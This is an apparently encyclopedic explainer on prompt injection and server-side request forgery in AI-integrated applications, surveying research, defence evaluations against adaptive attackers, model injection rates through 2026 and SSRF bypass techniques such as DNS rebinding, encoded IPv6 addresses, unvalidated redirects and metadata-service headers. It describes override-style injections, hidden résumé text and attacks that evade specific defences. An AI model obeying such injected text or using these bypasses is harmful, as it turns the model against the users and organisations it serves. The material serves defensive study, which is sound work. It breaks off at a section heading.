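# Prompt Injection and Server-Side Request Forgery in AI-Integrated Applications: the Research of Late 2025 and Its Effect on Engineering Practice

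## How AI-integrated applications work and where the two attacks enter

Prompt injection and server-side request forgery (SSRF) both attack software through untrusted input. In prompt injection, the input is text that makes a language model depart from what its developer or user intended. In SSRF, the input makes a server send a request, chosen by the attacker, to a place the attacker cannot reach directly. SSRF is the older problem and also affects web applications that contain no AI. A large language model (LLM) continues a sequence of text, and in AI-integrated applications it also chooses actions. These applications can be vulnerable to both attacks because they read text that anyone may have written and often fetch web addresses from inside a company's own network.

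Researchers published several findings on both attacks between about September 2025 and January 2026. By then, many products ran the model as an agent that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results. A planted sentence could therefore make the model send an email or an internal web request, whereas in a plain chatbot it could only spoil an answer.

### One request through a support chatbot

An online shop might have a support chatbot that can look up orders and open web pages. *Web LLM attacks*, a training page from PortSwigger, which makes the security testing tool Burp Suite, describes the usual workflow for such a system. Following a single question through the chatbot shows most of the steps.

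A customer asks where order 4417 is. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. It contains the developer's instructions (be polite, discuss only orders and products), a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the new question. The application then sends the context to the model, which often runs on another company's servers.

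The model returns text, which is sometimes a finished reply. Here it is a tool call, structured output that names a function (the order look-up) and supplies its argument (4417). The model cannot run the function itself, so the application reads the tool call, runs the function with its own database password or access key, and appends the result to the context as a new message. It then calls the model again. If the order record contains a courier's tracking address, the model may next output a second tool call to fetch the page at that address, and the application adds the page's text to the context. The cycle ends when the model produces a reply for the customer instead of another call.

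Text therefore enters at more points than the chat box. An order record may include a delivery note that a buyer typed, a product page carries reviews, and the courier's page belongs to a different company. All of this text enters the same context as the developer's instructions. The application then carries out each tool call with its own privileges. PortSwigger points out that the customer may not know these calls took place, and advises asking the user to confirm before the application calls an outside programming interface (API).

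Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually creates no new low-level flaw. It turns ordinary language into database queries, web addresses and tool arguments, and a conventional component then handles that output as if it were trustworthy. Similarly, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, define an "LLM system" broadly, to include the user interface, the APIs, the databases and the modules that process input and output, because they count a weakness in any of these parts as a weakness of the whole system.

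### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection*, a long-running series of blog posts. A developer builds a translation service by placing the instruction "translate the following from English into French" in front of whatever the user types. A user then types an instruction to disregard that and write a pirate poem in Spanish, and the service produces the poem. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also counts cases where a user sets off the unexpected behaviour by accident as direct injection.

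Indirect prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in content that the model retrieves, such as a web page, email or review. Willison imagines an assistant whose owner asks for a summary of five recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and then delete it. The attacker has never logged in. In the support chatbot, an attacker can put instructions to the model in a product review, which the shop's own software adds to the context the next time a customer asks about that product.

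Direct injection mostly targets the developer or the company that runs the service, and the attacker can do little beyond what the application allows any user to do. With indirect injection, the attacker acts through another user's session, with that person's mail, files and permissions. The indirect form also suits attackers who want to reach many people, because one poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant opens it.

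Several people independently discovered direct prompt injection in 2022. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May as "command injection". In September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter, and Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in a blog post, though a Twitter user had already used the phrase in May. The name alludes to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the application inserts them into its own query.

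Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic measurements of prompt injection in *Ignore Previous Prompt* in November 2022. They studied goal hijacking, in which attackers make the model print a string they choose, and prompt leaking, in which attackers make it print the developer's hidden instructions. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, added short handwritten attacks, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. Against text-davinci-002, then a recent version of GPT-3, the best hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the best leaking attack 23.6%.

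Small changes in wording had a large effect on these figures. A request to print the instructions leaked them in 2.9% of attempts, while a request to spell-check them did so in 23.6%. A single success rate for "prompt injection" therefore depends as much on the attacker's persistence as on the model. The same experiment also led to a claim that more capable models are more vulnerable, because the smallest model was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from five models of one family, none of which resembles a current system, and the third-largest was less vulnerable than the next smaller one.

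Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form in February 2023. Until then, they observe, most work had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on applications they had built themselves for the purpose. Their catalogue of delivery routes still covers most of what researchers have used since:

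- The attacker leaves the text where retrieval will find it, on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository, and may use search-engine tricks to promote the page.
- The attacker sends the text to the target, for example in an email that an assistant will process.
- The attacker persuades the user to paste it in, perhaps by adding it to a snippet that the user copies from a web page.
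- A short first text makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or the text hides in an image or an encoding.

They also found that instructions on a web page worked when the user could not see them. The browser sidebar they tested passed both the visible and hidden text of the page to the model.

PortSwigger also counts poisoned training data as indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues use the term for text that the application retrieves while the model is in use, and most later research on agents does the same.

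### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training so that it produces material it was trained to refuse, for example by disguising the request as fiction. Writers disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP classes it as one form of prompt injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates the two by their disguise, describing jailbreaking as a malicious prompt that passes for a harmless one and injection as user input that passes for a system-level instruction. Moia and colleagues note that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

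Willison (2024) objected to conflating prompt injection with jailbreaking in a post whose title states that the two "are not the same thing". By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from a developer to untrusted text from someone else, regardless of what the model can be persuaded to do.

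Willison's distinction is more useful for application developers. Forwarding an email and opening a web page are both acceptable actions for an assistant, and training a model to refuse weapons recipes gives it no reason to refuse them. Whether they are harmful depends on who asked, which can't be determined from the wording of the request. Good results on a jailbreaking test are therefore weak evidence that a model resists injection. Similarly, an application can restrict a model's tools so tightly that injected text achieves nothing, while the model itself may still be easy to jailbreak.

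### Server-side request forgery without a model

PortSwigger's *Server-side request forgery (SSRF)* explains the flaw using an online shop that has no AI. When a customer checks whether an item is in stock, the browser sends the shop's server the web address of the stock system, which is on another machine. The server fetches that address and returns the result to the customer. Because the address comes from the browser, an attacker can replace it with the address of the shop's own administration page. The server then fetches that page and sends it to the attacker.

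An outsider who requested the administration page directly would need a password. The forged request gets through because it comes from the server. It goes to the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost"), which a computer uses to reach itself and other machines cannot use to reach it. Developers often let such requests through unchecked, and PortSwigger gives three plausible reasons. The access check may sit in a separate component in front of the application, which a loopback request bypasses. Some systems let a local administrator in without a login so that they can recover from a lost password. Or the administration page may listen on a port that outsiders cannot normally reach.

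Attackers can also target other machines in the same organisation. These usually have private addresses, such as those beginning 192.168, which the public internet does not route. Because outsiders cannot reach these machines directly, their operators tend to protect them less, and some of the machines offer sensitive functions to any caller who can connect. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, in MDN's reference for web developers, adds that the address need not be a web address. If the fetching code accepts the "file" scheme, the server may return the contents of files on its own disk.

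Rented cloud machines have a further target, the metadata service, which is an internal web address where software on the machine looks up facts about its surroundings. The service can also issue credentials, short-lived keys that let the software open the company's storage or databases, so developers do not have to write passwords into their code. A forged request that reaches the service may therefore return keys that work well beyond the one machine. PentesterLab's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* lists both cloud metadata and internal services as things the flaw can expose.

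In the standard example of SSRF, the attacker can read the page the server fetches. In blind SSRF, the server sends the request but does not return the response to the attacker, which makes the flaw harder to exploit. MDN notes that status codes and response times can still reveal information about the target, and that an attacker can make the server send enough requests to overwhelm a system. PortSwigger reports that blind SSRF sometimes leads to full control of a server.

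Server-side request forgery in an AI application tends to be the kind where the attacker can read the response, because the application puts the result of each tool call back into the context, and the model can repeat it in a reply. A web-fetching tool that accepts any address and runs on a server that can reach the internal network has the same flaw as the stock checker, and the attacker can supply the address in plain English.

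### The confused deputy and MCP servers

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file, but its users do not. When a user names the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrites it.

The shop's server is such a deputy when it fetches its own administration page for a stranger. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the term to language models in applications with tools. PortSwigger likewise compares attacks on LLM integrations to SSRF, because in both the attacker uses a server-side system to reach a component that is otherwise closed. The comparison is limited because the source of a tool call is harder to trace. In the stock checker, a developer can identify the one parameter that came from outside, but a tool call has no reliable record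 of which passage in the context led to it. The application therefore cannot easily tell whether the request came from the customer, the developer or whoever wrote a review.

Applications increasingly use tools provided by third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting models to outside software, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to models through it. The application gets a list of tools from the server and copies their names and descriptions into the context. When the model calls one of these tools, the application passes the call to the server, which does the work and returns a result. An MCP server may run on a remote machine or on a developer's own laptop, and it often holds its own credentials, such as those for a code repository or a mailbox. Each server is therefore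 another possible deputy, and its tool descriptions add third-party text to the context.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Security researchers refer to flaws by public identifiers. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in one product or component. It consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2024-8309, which Moia and colleagues list among the records for software used to build and run LLM systems. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of weakness. CWE-918 covers server-side request forgery in general, and hundreds of CVEs can point to it. Prompt injection received its own entry, CWE-1427, only in late 2024.

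The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor records whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or only locally, and whether the attack requires an account or some action by the victim. The assessor also rates how badly a successful attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula combines these ratings into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

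The basic score measures how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it, not how likely that is. Two assessors may also score the same flaw differently. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, one may count a user's routine request for a summary as an action by the victim and the other may not. CVE counts also need caution, because when a company repairs a service that runs only on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and the company may never publish a CVE number.

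## How injected text changes what a model does

The application behind the shop's support chatbot keeps the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of each product review as separate items. When the application calls the model, software joins these items into one string and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats this until it has produced a reply or a tool call.

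Every token in the context can affect the model's output. The model applies the same learned weights to a sentence from a review as to a sentence from the developer, and no separate step checks who wrote a sentence before it can influence the output. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a model only predicts the "next token" and does not distinguish between data and instructions.

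A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be much less useful. People ask assistants to follow a set-up guide on a web page, or to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. The model therefore has to infer which instructions the user wants it to follow, and an attacker may have written some of the text it uses to do so.

### Role markers and instruction hierarchies

Applications label each message with a role, such as system (the developer), user or tool result. The provider's software puts reserved markers around each message to indicate where the message starts and which role it has. Well-built software prevents ordinary text from producing these markers, so an attacker who writes a product review can't insert a genuine one. However, the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text. They affect the output because the model learned from them in training, and nothing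 forces it to ignore instructions inside a tool result.

Instruction-hierarchy training tries to give roles more influence over the model's response. Developers rank the roles, usually system above user and user above tool results, and train the model on conflicting instructions where the correct response follows the higher role. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes also including the ranking in the numbers the model computes between input and output.

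These methods change how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction. They train a preference whose reliability depends on how well it generalises to wording that was not in the training data, so they lack the guarantee of a hard boundary, which would give the same result for every possible input.

Models treat the punctuation inside a message loosely, as research from July 2026 shows. Agents often receive data in a structured format that uses quotation marks, brackets or tags to separate a trusted field, such as a sender's name, from untrusted text, such as the body of the email. A conventional parser applies strict rules to these characters, but a model only estimates where one field ends and the next begins. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes how researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois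 Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft exploited this. They put imitation punctuation into fields that an attacker controls, and models often treated it as real structure. Inexact imitations, such as curly quotation marks and dollar signs, also worked.

In one demonstration, a product review reused the identifier of a real button on the page. Browser agents that should have clicked "Read More" clicked "Buy Now" and placed an order. The review did not need to tell the agent to buy anything, because the agent was still carrying out the user's task but relying on a false fact about the page. Training a model to disregard commands in retrieved text would therefore not necessarily have helped.

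### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave prompt injection a formal definition that researchers can test against. They describe the user's job as a target task with two parts, a target instruction sᵗ and target data xᵗ. The application joins the two strings, an operation they write as ⊕, and passes the result to the model f. Without an attack, the user receives:

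f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ)

The attacker chooses an injected task, which has its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack 𝒜 combines these with the target data to produce compromised data x̃:

x̃ = 𝒜(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

A prompt injection attack is defined as modifying the target data so that the application performs the injected task instead of the target task. The application unknowingly runs f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), where f is the model, sᵗ is the target instruction, and x̃ is the modified data appended to it.

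Their example is a tool that screens job applicants. The target instruction is to say, yes or no, whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The target data is the text of the résumé. An applicant adds an injected instruction, "print", and injected data, "yes", perhaps in white letters that the hiring manager cannot see but that remain when the PDF is converted to text. The applicant cannot change the target instruction and does not need to know its wording.

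The attacks that Liu and colleagues compare differ only in how 𝒜 joins the pieces. The simplest appends the injected task to the résumé. Others add a line break to suggest a new section, tell the model to ignore what came before, or supply a fake answer so that the target task appears finished. An attack that combined these techniques worked more consistently than the earlier ones across ten models and seven tasks. None of the ten defences that Liu and colleagues tested was sufficient. Those meant to prevent the attack, such as putting delimiters around the data, had limited effect or made the application worse at its normal work, and even the best detector missed a large share of compromised data in many settings.

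The definition fits classifiers and translators better than agents. It requires the injected task to replace the target task, but an agent can forward a mailbox to a stranger and still deliver the summary its owner asked for. The definition fits the misleading product review even less well, because the review may contain no injected instruction. Tests of agents therefore usually check whether the attacker's chosen action took place, regardless of whether the user's task also succeeded.

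### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to databases. Suppose the shop lets staff search for orders by surname, and its code pastes the surname between quotation marks in a query. Someone who types a quotation mark can end the surname early and add a command, which the database will run. The standard fix is a parameterised query. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately, so the surname cannot change the structure of the command.

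David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He extends the comparison to other flaws in which a system executes data as instructions, such as buffer overflows, where input spills into memory that controls a program. Some ARM processors counter these by tagging memory with its purpose. In each case, engineers could enforce a separation between instructions and data because the system already handles them differently. Current research on prompt injection tries to detect attacks, train models to rank instructions, or mark which text is data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose that separation on a technology that does not distinguish between the two.

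The NCSC was previously more willing to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause well. Both flaws arise when a developer joins trusted and untrusted text and then relies on the result as if the two were still separate. Blocking known bad phrases works poorly against both because attackers can rephrase. David C also thinks history may repeat itself. Developers built SQL databases into many websites before they dealt with the risk, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults followed only after a decade of breaches.

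Prompt injection is harder to fix than the comparison with SQL injection suggests. An SQL attack depends on exact punctuation, so a developer can defeat it by escaping that punctuation, which means marking a quotation mark, for example, as an ordinary character. In the July 2026 tests, an escaped quotation mark still deceived models. A developer can also confirm that a parameterised query is safe by reading the code, but can only estimate a model's resistance by attacking it.

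David C writes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the same way. His argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future design that could separate instructions from data. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

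Developers can still use parameterised queries outside the model. If the chatbot's order look-up accepts only an order number and places it in a fixed query, injected text cannot rewrite the query. But it can still make the model use its authority to request another customer's order. David C therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the system's actions through safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement.

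### How twelve defences performed against adaptive attackers

Developers of defences had often reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that these results came from weak tests. Most evaluations reused a fixed list of attack texts written against other systems, or ran a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues instead tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their method to counter the particular defence.

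The researchers used four kinds of attack. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes attack texts, receives a score for each and updates its weights to produce better ones. The search attack keeps the most promising texts and has a language model write variations on them. The gradient attack uses the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the attack text, though the researchers found it unreliable. The fourth was an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

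| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to set trusted and retrieved text apart | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
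| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Succeeded in every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each (search) |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |
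| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method (search) |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaking, and the other ten address prompt injection. For some of these, the results differed sharply from those of static tests. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

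The successful attacks were tailored to each defence, which is why the fixed lists were a poor guide to how well the defences worked. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the search produced a text that presented the attacker's actions as a step the model had to complete first. StruQ ("structured queries") is one of the closer attempts at a parameterised query for models, but the model still followed an attack that imitated a system message in ordinary text. The texts that got past the classifiers read like dull company policy and contained nothing obviously hostile.

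MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, was harder to evade by accident. But an attacker who knew about the second run could write an instruction that applied only when the model was not summarising. The model then ignored the instruction in the second run, so MELON did not detect the attack.

Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, even with limited feedback. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

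Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their programs favourable conditions. For example, the search attack on the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The researchers also warn against comparing success rates across defences, because the tests followed different procedures. The results are therefore strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a static test does not show that a defence is robust, but weaker evidence about how often real attackers would succeed.

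They still consider classifiers somewhat useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. David C also recommends marking untrusted data, which can make injection harder. Developers may reasonably use either measure, but given the results from adaptive attacks, they have little reason to rely on one where a single successful attack would be serious.

### What happens over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

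1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Halving the success rate per attempt roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, so a large improvement in a model may barely slow an attacker with an automated tool.

In one benchmark, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

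The likely reason is that the attack works more often in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 20 and never works in the other 19. The average success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100, although the formula predicts more than 99%. Real scenarios fall between these extremes, but any variation between them makes the success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts.

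Learning has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk based on Gray Swan's public contests, Zou reports that 15–50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. An attacker could therefore refine a text on a model they control, and their first attempt on the victim's system may already have a high chance of success.

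A system can also fail completely even when few individual attempts succeed. Zou describes tests of 50 agents in which about one conversation in 25 produced a violation, yet the overall attack success rate was 100%. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, against 22 models in a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025.

Repetition works differently when an attacker publishes one page for many people's assistants to read. The attempts share the same wording, and often the same model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The formula is therefore little help in estimating how many victims the page will have. If the wording works on a popular model, it may work on a large fraction of the assistants that open the page.

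### Injection rates of current models

Models became substantially better at resisting prompt injection during 2026, at least on published tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The results are from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection and include other companies' models.

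OpenAI states in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time in August, while attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests succeeded 3.77% of the time.

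Gray Swan then began publishing results under its own name. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists some of the tracker's injection results from December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives another injection result, for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Test (2026) | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
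|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
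| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, August | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

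*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. The model therefore still failed close to 3% of the indirect tests.

The number of attempts explains some apparent contradictions in these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol looks far weaker in Gray Swan's test than in OpenAI's, but a 20% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts is only about 1.5% per attempt if the attempts are independent. The July and December results should also be read separately, because Gray Swan had a version 2.0 of its injection benchmark by December. Google's lead over Anthropic in the tracker is small, and the choice of model matters much more at the other end of the table. A company that runs Nemotron as its agent without further protection should expect a persistent attacker to succeed.

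Gray Swan's figures may still understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The company collects attacks through public contests, so a new model may be tested on texts that people wrote against other models, which is close to the static testing that Nasr and colleagues criticised. OpenAI tests its models with attacks from GPT-Red, which it also uses to make them more robust, so a model may resist GPT-Red better than it resists an attacker who uses different methods.

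An attack's success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards. These rates may be higher than Opus 4.6's coding result because the test was harder.

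No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model with a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20. A score of zero also applies only to the attacks in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found a 0.00% success rate, and a researcher's later targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts.

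Open competitions avoid some of these problems because people adapt their attacks to the models they face. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a large contest on indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan designed with the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. Those models predate Opus 5 and Gemini 4, so the results do not show how the current leading models would fare.

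Tests built around office work give less reassuring results than the system cards. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark successfully attacked frontier models from every provider and is the only known benchmark to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker also records successes against that model. Both benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in AI security, which may favour scenarios that produce high failure rates.

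Cruder attacks, by contrast, now fail against most models. When the security company Zscaler tested 26 models on a scam website's hidden payment instructions, only four (two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) made the payment, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

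## How AI applications are made to send requests inside their own network

When a model calls a tool to open a web page, ordinary network code sends the request and determines which machines it can reach. Injected text may supply the address, but in many AI applications an attacker can also enter it directly through a settings form, an API description or a request header. A model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent these direct attacks, because they don't require deceiving the model.

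### The five steps of a server-side fetch

Suppose the shop's chatbot opens the courier's tracking page at courier.example/track/4417. The server that runs the tool receives this address as a string of characters and goes through five steps:

1. It parses the string. The scheme (here https) gives the method of access, the host name (courier.example) identifies the machine, and the path (/track/4417) identifies the page.
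2. It resolves the host name by asking the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, for the matching numeric address.
3. It connects to that numeric address and sends a request. The request includes headers, which are named lines of extra information such as a login key.
4. It follows any redirect. A website can reply with a new address instead of a page, and the server then starts again with the new address.
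5. It returns the response, which the application adds to the context.

To keep such a tool out of the internal network, developers usually check the address before the server connects. A typical check refuses loopback and private addresses, as well as 169.254.169.254, where the large cloud providers run their metadata services. But the check only covers the address as a string, and later steps determine which machine the server contacts.

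Some servers do not check the addresses they are asked to fetch. In 2025, the security company Tenable reported a flaw in the Microsoft Learn MCP Server, which gives models access to Microsoft's documentation. The description of the server's fetching tool limited it to certain domains, but no code enforced the limit. A model that read the description would probably respect the limit, but an attacker could call the server directly with any address. Tenable showed that this worked without a login.

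### How an address can pass the check and still lead inside

The code that checks an address and the code that connects to it often come from different libraries, which may parse the same string differently. For example, the standard that browsers follow treats a backslash as a forward slash, which ends the host name, while an older internet standard does not allow backslashes in an address at all. If the checking library ends the host name at the backslash and the connecting library reads past it, the server contacts a different machine from the one it checked.

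Numeric addresses cause similar trouble because the same address can be written in several ways. An older IPv4 address consists of four numbers, such as 192.0.2.1. A newer IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address, written either in that form or in hexadecimal, as c000:201. LibreChat, an open-source chat application modelled on ChatGPT, had a function meant to recognise private addresses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-31943* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the function missed IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 addresses once other code had converted them to hexadecimal. Any logged-in user could therefore reach the loopback address, private machines and the metadata service.

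A check that looks only at the host name has a larger gap. Anyone can register a domain and point its DNS entry to any IP address, including a private one. The name looks like any other public website's, but it directs the server to a machine on its own network.

Resolving the name before checking it helps, but may still leave a gap between the check and the connection. In DNS rebinding, the attacker runs the name server for their own domain and controls its answers. When the checking code looks up the name, the name server returns a harmless public address with an expiry time close to zero, so that the application does not reuse it. The connecting library then looks up the name again, the name server returns an internal address, and the application connects to it without checking it.

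### Redirects, headers and responses

Most HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a developer may check the first address without realizing that the library will contact others. An attacker can submit the address of a public website they control, which then redirects the server to an internal machine. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, part of a series of security exercises, describes this flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw's code for downloading plugins followed redirects without validating them (CVE-2026-41297), so a download could end at an internal server. Bishop Fox recommends checking the IP address after every redirect.

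An attacker may next need to add a header to the request. The metadata service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rejects requests without a particular header. Amazon's cloud, AWS, has two versions of its metadata service. IMDSv1 answers any plain request, while IMDSv2 requires the caller to get a temporary token with one type of request and then send it in a header with another type.

Both cloud providers rely on the attacker in an SSRF usually controlling the address but not the headers or the type of request. AI applications often remove this limitation. Their users want to connect models to many APIs, which expect access keys under different header names, so the application provides one field for the header's name and another for its value. An attacker can fill in these fields with whatever the metadata service requires.

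Headers that the server adds automatically are also a risk. Bishop Fox warns against token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the caller's access token to another service without checking which service it was issued for. If an attacker can also choose the destination, the server may send the token to the attacker.

The last step, returning the response, rarely stops an attack on an AI application. A stock checker expects a number, so it may reject a page of credentials, but a tool that reads web pages for a model has to return almost any text.

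### The flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPT Actions

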